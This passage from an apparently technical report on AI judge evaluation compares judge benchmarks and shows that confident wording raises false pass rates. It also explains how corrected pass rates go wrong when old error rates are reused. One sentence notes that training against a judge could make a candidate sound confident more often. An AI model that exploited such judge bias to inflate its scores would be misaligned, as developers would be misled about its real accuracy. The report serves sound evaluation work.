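| JudgeReva, 139 hard items | 50% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 76.3% | GPT-4o: 59.7% |

Some judges from early 2026 have nearly solved JudgeBench, and stronger models have come out since. But scores still vary a lot between recent models: Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%, while GPT-5.4 scored 81.2%. Larger models aren't always better judges either, since Qwen3.5-122B scored below the 27B model on all three test sets that Chen and colleagues used.

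Scores are comparable only under the same scoring rules. GPT-4o scored 66.7% on JudgeBench when Norman and colleagues tested it, but 51.1% when tested by Li and colleagues, who counted an item as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both presentation orders. Under that stricter rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 66.4% on JudgeBench to 15.6% on JudgeBench-Pro, which is worse than guessing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 86.8% to 71.4%. A developer who compared these two models only on JudgeBench's ordinary pairs would have badly underestimated the difference between them.

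JudgeReva shows that a judge's overall score can differ widely from its score on one type of wrong answer. On the hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score but chose correctly in only 36.7% of the pairs where the wrong answer left out a necessary qualification. Llama 3.3 70B scored lower overall, at 68.3%, but got 56.7% of those pairs right. These figures are rough because there were only 30 such pairs, but neither judge did well on them.

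None of these six sets isolates confidence. Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, the highest score in Chen and colleagues' comparison. But its accuracy fell by 27.1 points when Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to short correct answers. A judge that isn't swayed by polished formatting can evidently still be swayed by a confident tone. EMBER and JudgeBiasBench test tone directly, but developers still need test cases made from the answers their own judge will grade.

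### Working out whether the judge tilts

Suppose the finished slice has 200 wrong answers, and the judge grades the neutral and confident version of each.

| | Confident version passes | Confident version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral version passes | 50 | 6 |
| Neutral version fails | 20 | 124 |

The judge passes 56 neutral answers and 70 confident ones, so its false pass rate rises from 28% to 35%. Confident wording changes 26 verdicts, 20 of them from FAIL to PASS.

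McNemar's test with the continuity correction gives

(|20 − 6| − 1)² / (20 + 6) = 169 / 26 = 6.5

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. If confident wording had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a hundred such tests. With so few changed verdicts, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, as Yang and colleagues did for their own comparisons. Here that gives 0.009, so the conclusion is the same.

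The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An approximate 95% interval for the 7-point rise runs from 2 to 12 points. Halving that width would take roughly four times as many answers.

The developer should run the same analysis on the right answers. If 20 of 200 right answers also pass only when worded confidently and 6 only when worded neutrally, the judge has become more lenient towards confident answers in general. If more right answers fail when worded confidently, the judge probably has some other problem, such as treating emphasis as bad style. Testing many phrases, rubrics and judges will also produce some p-values below 0.05 by chance. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons and used Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Only two differences remained significant.

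### Correcting a reported pass rate

Once a developer has measured a judge's true and false pass rates, they can use them to estimate how many answers are really correct. Rearranging the formula for the reported pass rate *q* gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and originally served to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

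Take the candidate from the start of the report that adopts a more confident tone. The judge now passes 77% of its answers, with a true pass rate of 0.95 and a false pass rate of 0.50. The corrected figure is

(0.77 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.60

which is the candidate's real accuracy. But if the developer still uses the false pass rate of 0.30 from before the change of tone, the result is

(0.77 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.72

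The candidate hasn't improved, but its raw pass rate rose from 69% to 77%, a false gain of 8 points. The outdated correction increases the false gain to 12 points.

Li gives the general rule. Let δ be the change in the reported pass rate that comes only from the judge's new error rates, and let J be the old TPR − FPR. A correction based on the old rates is then wrong by

δ / J

In the example, the false pass rate has risen by 0.20 and 40% of the answers are wrong, so δ is 0.08. Dividing by J, which is 0.65, gives an error of 12 points. The error is much larger when the judge barely separates right answers from wrong ones. If J were 0.25, the same change would cause an error of 32 points.

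The correction is useful when the rates stay the same, because it restores the full difference between two candidates, which the raw pass rates shrink.

### What happened when Li reused old rates

Li tested this on 20 pairs of successive coding agent versions, using the same 250 software issues throughout. Three judges evaluated each pair, for a total of 60 comparisons. In each comparison, Li used the judge's error rates on the old version's patches to correct the new version's pass rate.

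The correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Estimates of the difference between two versions were off by an average of 3.8 points with the raw verdicts and 19.5 points with the corrected ones.

| Judge | Average error without correction | Average error with the old version's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

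The judges' median values of J on these pairs were 0.19 to 0.38, so the formula greatly magnified every change in the error rates. In 35% of the comparisons, the corrected success rate was below 0% or above 100%. Li also resampled the tasks 2,000 times to see how stable the results were. In 24.6% of these resamples, J was zero or negative for at least one old version, which makes the correction meaningless.

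Random error in the measured rates explains only part of this. Li simulated judges whose accuracy varied by task but not by agent. Reusing the old rates multiplied the average error by 1.7 for the simulated judges and by 5.2 for the real ones.

The main reason is that the judges' false pass rates varied widely between agents, from 7.5% to 95.0% for Gemini, 9.5% to 90.0% for GPT-5 mini and 2.0% to 69.0% for GPT-6 Sol. All three judges tended to pass more of the failed patches from stronger agents, even on the same issues. Li found the same pattern in eight versions built on a different agent framework. Nobody has shown what makes those patches more convincing. The agents' final messages can't explain it, because the judges didn't see them in this experiment.

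The added error varied with the task and the judge. On web tasks that experts had labelled, reusing one agent's rates for another raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. For Claude Opus 5.5, which had incomplete data on the coding tasks, it rose from 3.5 to 5.2. On the customer-service runs, reusing the other agent's rates made all 16 comparisons worse, with errors averaging 28 points on airline tasks and 46 on retail tasks. Old rates may therefore add only about two points of error, but a developer can't know whether they still apply without labelling some of the new version's answers.

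Li advises labelling the same random sample of tasks for both versions and comparing those labels directly. The judge's verdicts on all the tasks can tighten the estimate, but they reduce the labelling needed only a little. With 80 labelled tasks, they narrowed the 95% interval from 14.9 points to 14.2.

### Why the slice's error rate doesn't apply to ordinary answers

It would be a mistake to use the false pass rate from a slice of confident wrong answers in the formula, even with fresh labels. The formula needs the rate for the same mix of wrong answers that produced *q*, and the slice has a different mix by design.

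Suppose a judge passes 69% of ordinary answers, with a true pass rate of 0.95 and an ordinary false pass rate of 0.30. The corrected accuracy is 60%. If the judge passes 60% of the wrong answers in a difficult slice and the developer uses that rate instead, the formula gives

(0.69 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.26

A candidate that gets 60% of its answers right would appear to get 26% right. If the slice rate were above 69%, its estimated accuracy would be negative.

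In the worked example, confident wording raised the false pass rate by 7 points. If only 2% of the wrong answers in ordinary traffic sound that confident, and the effect on them is the same, confident wording adds about 0.14 points to the overall false pass rate. That effect would grow if training against this judge made the candidate sound confident more often.

A developer therefore needs two labelled sets. The first is the slice of confident wrong answers, used to compare how well different judges or rubrics resist confident wording. It can stay fixed so that results remain comparable. The second, used for the correction, is a random sample of the current candidate's ordinary answers, and it needs new labels whenever the candidate changes.
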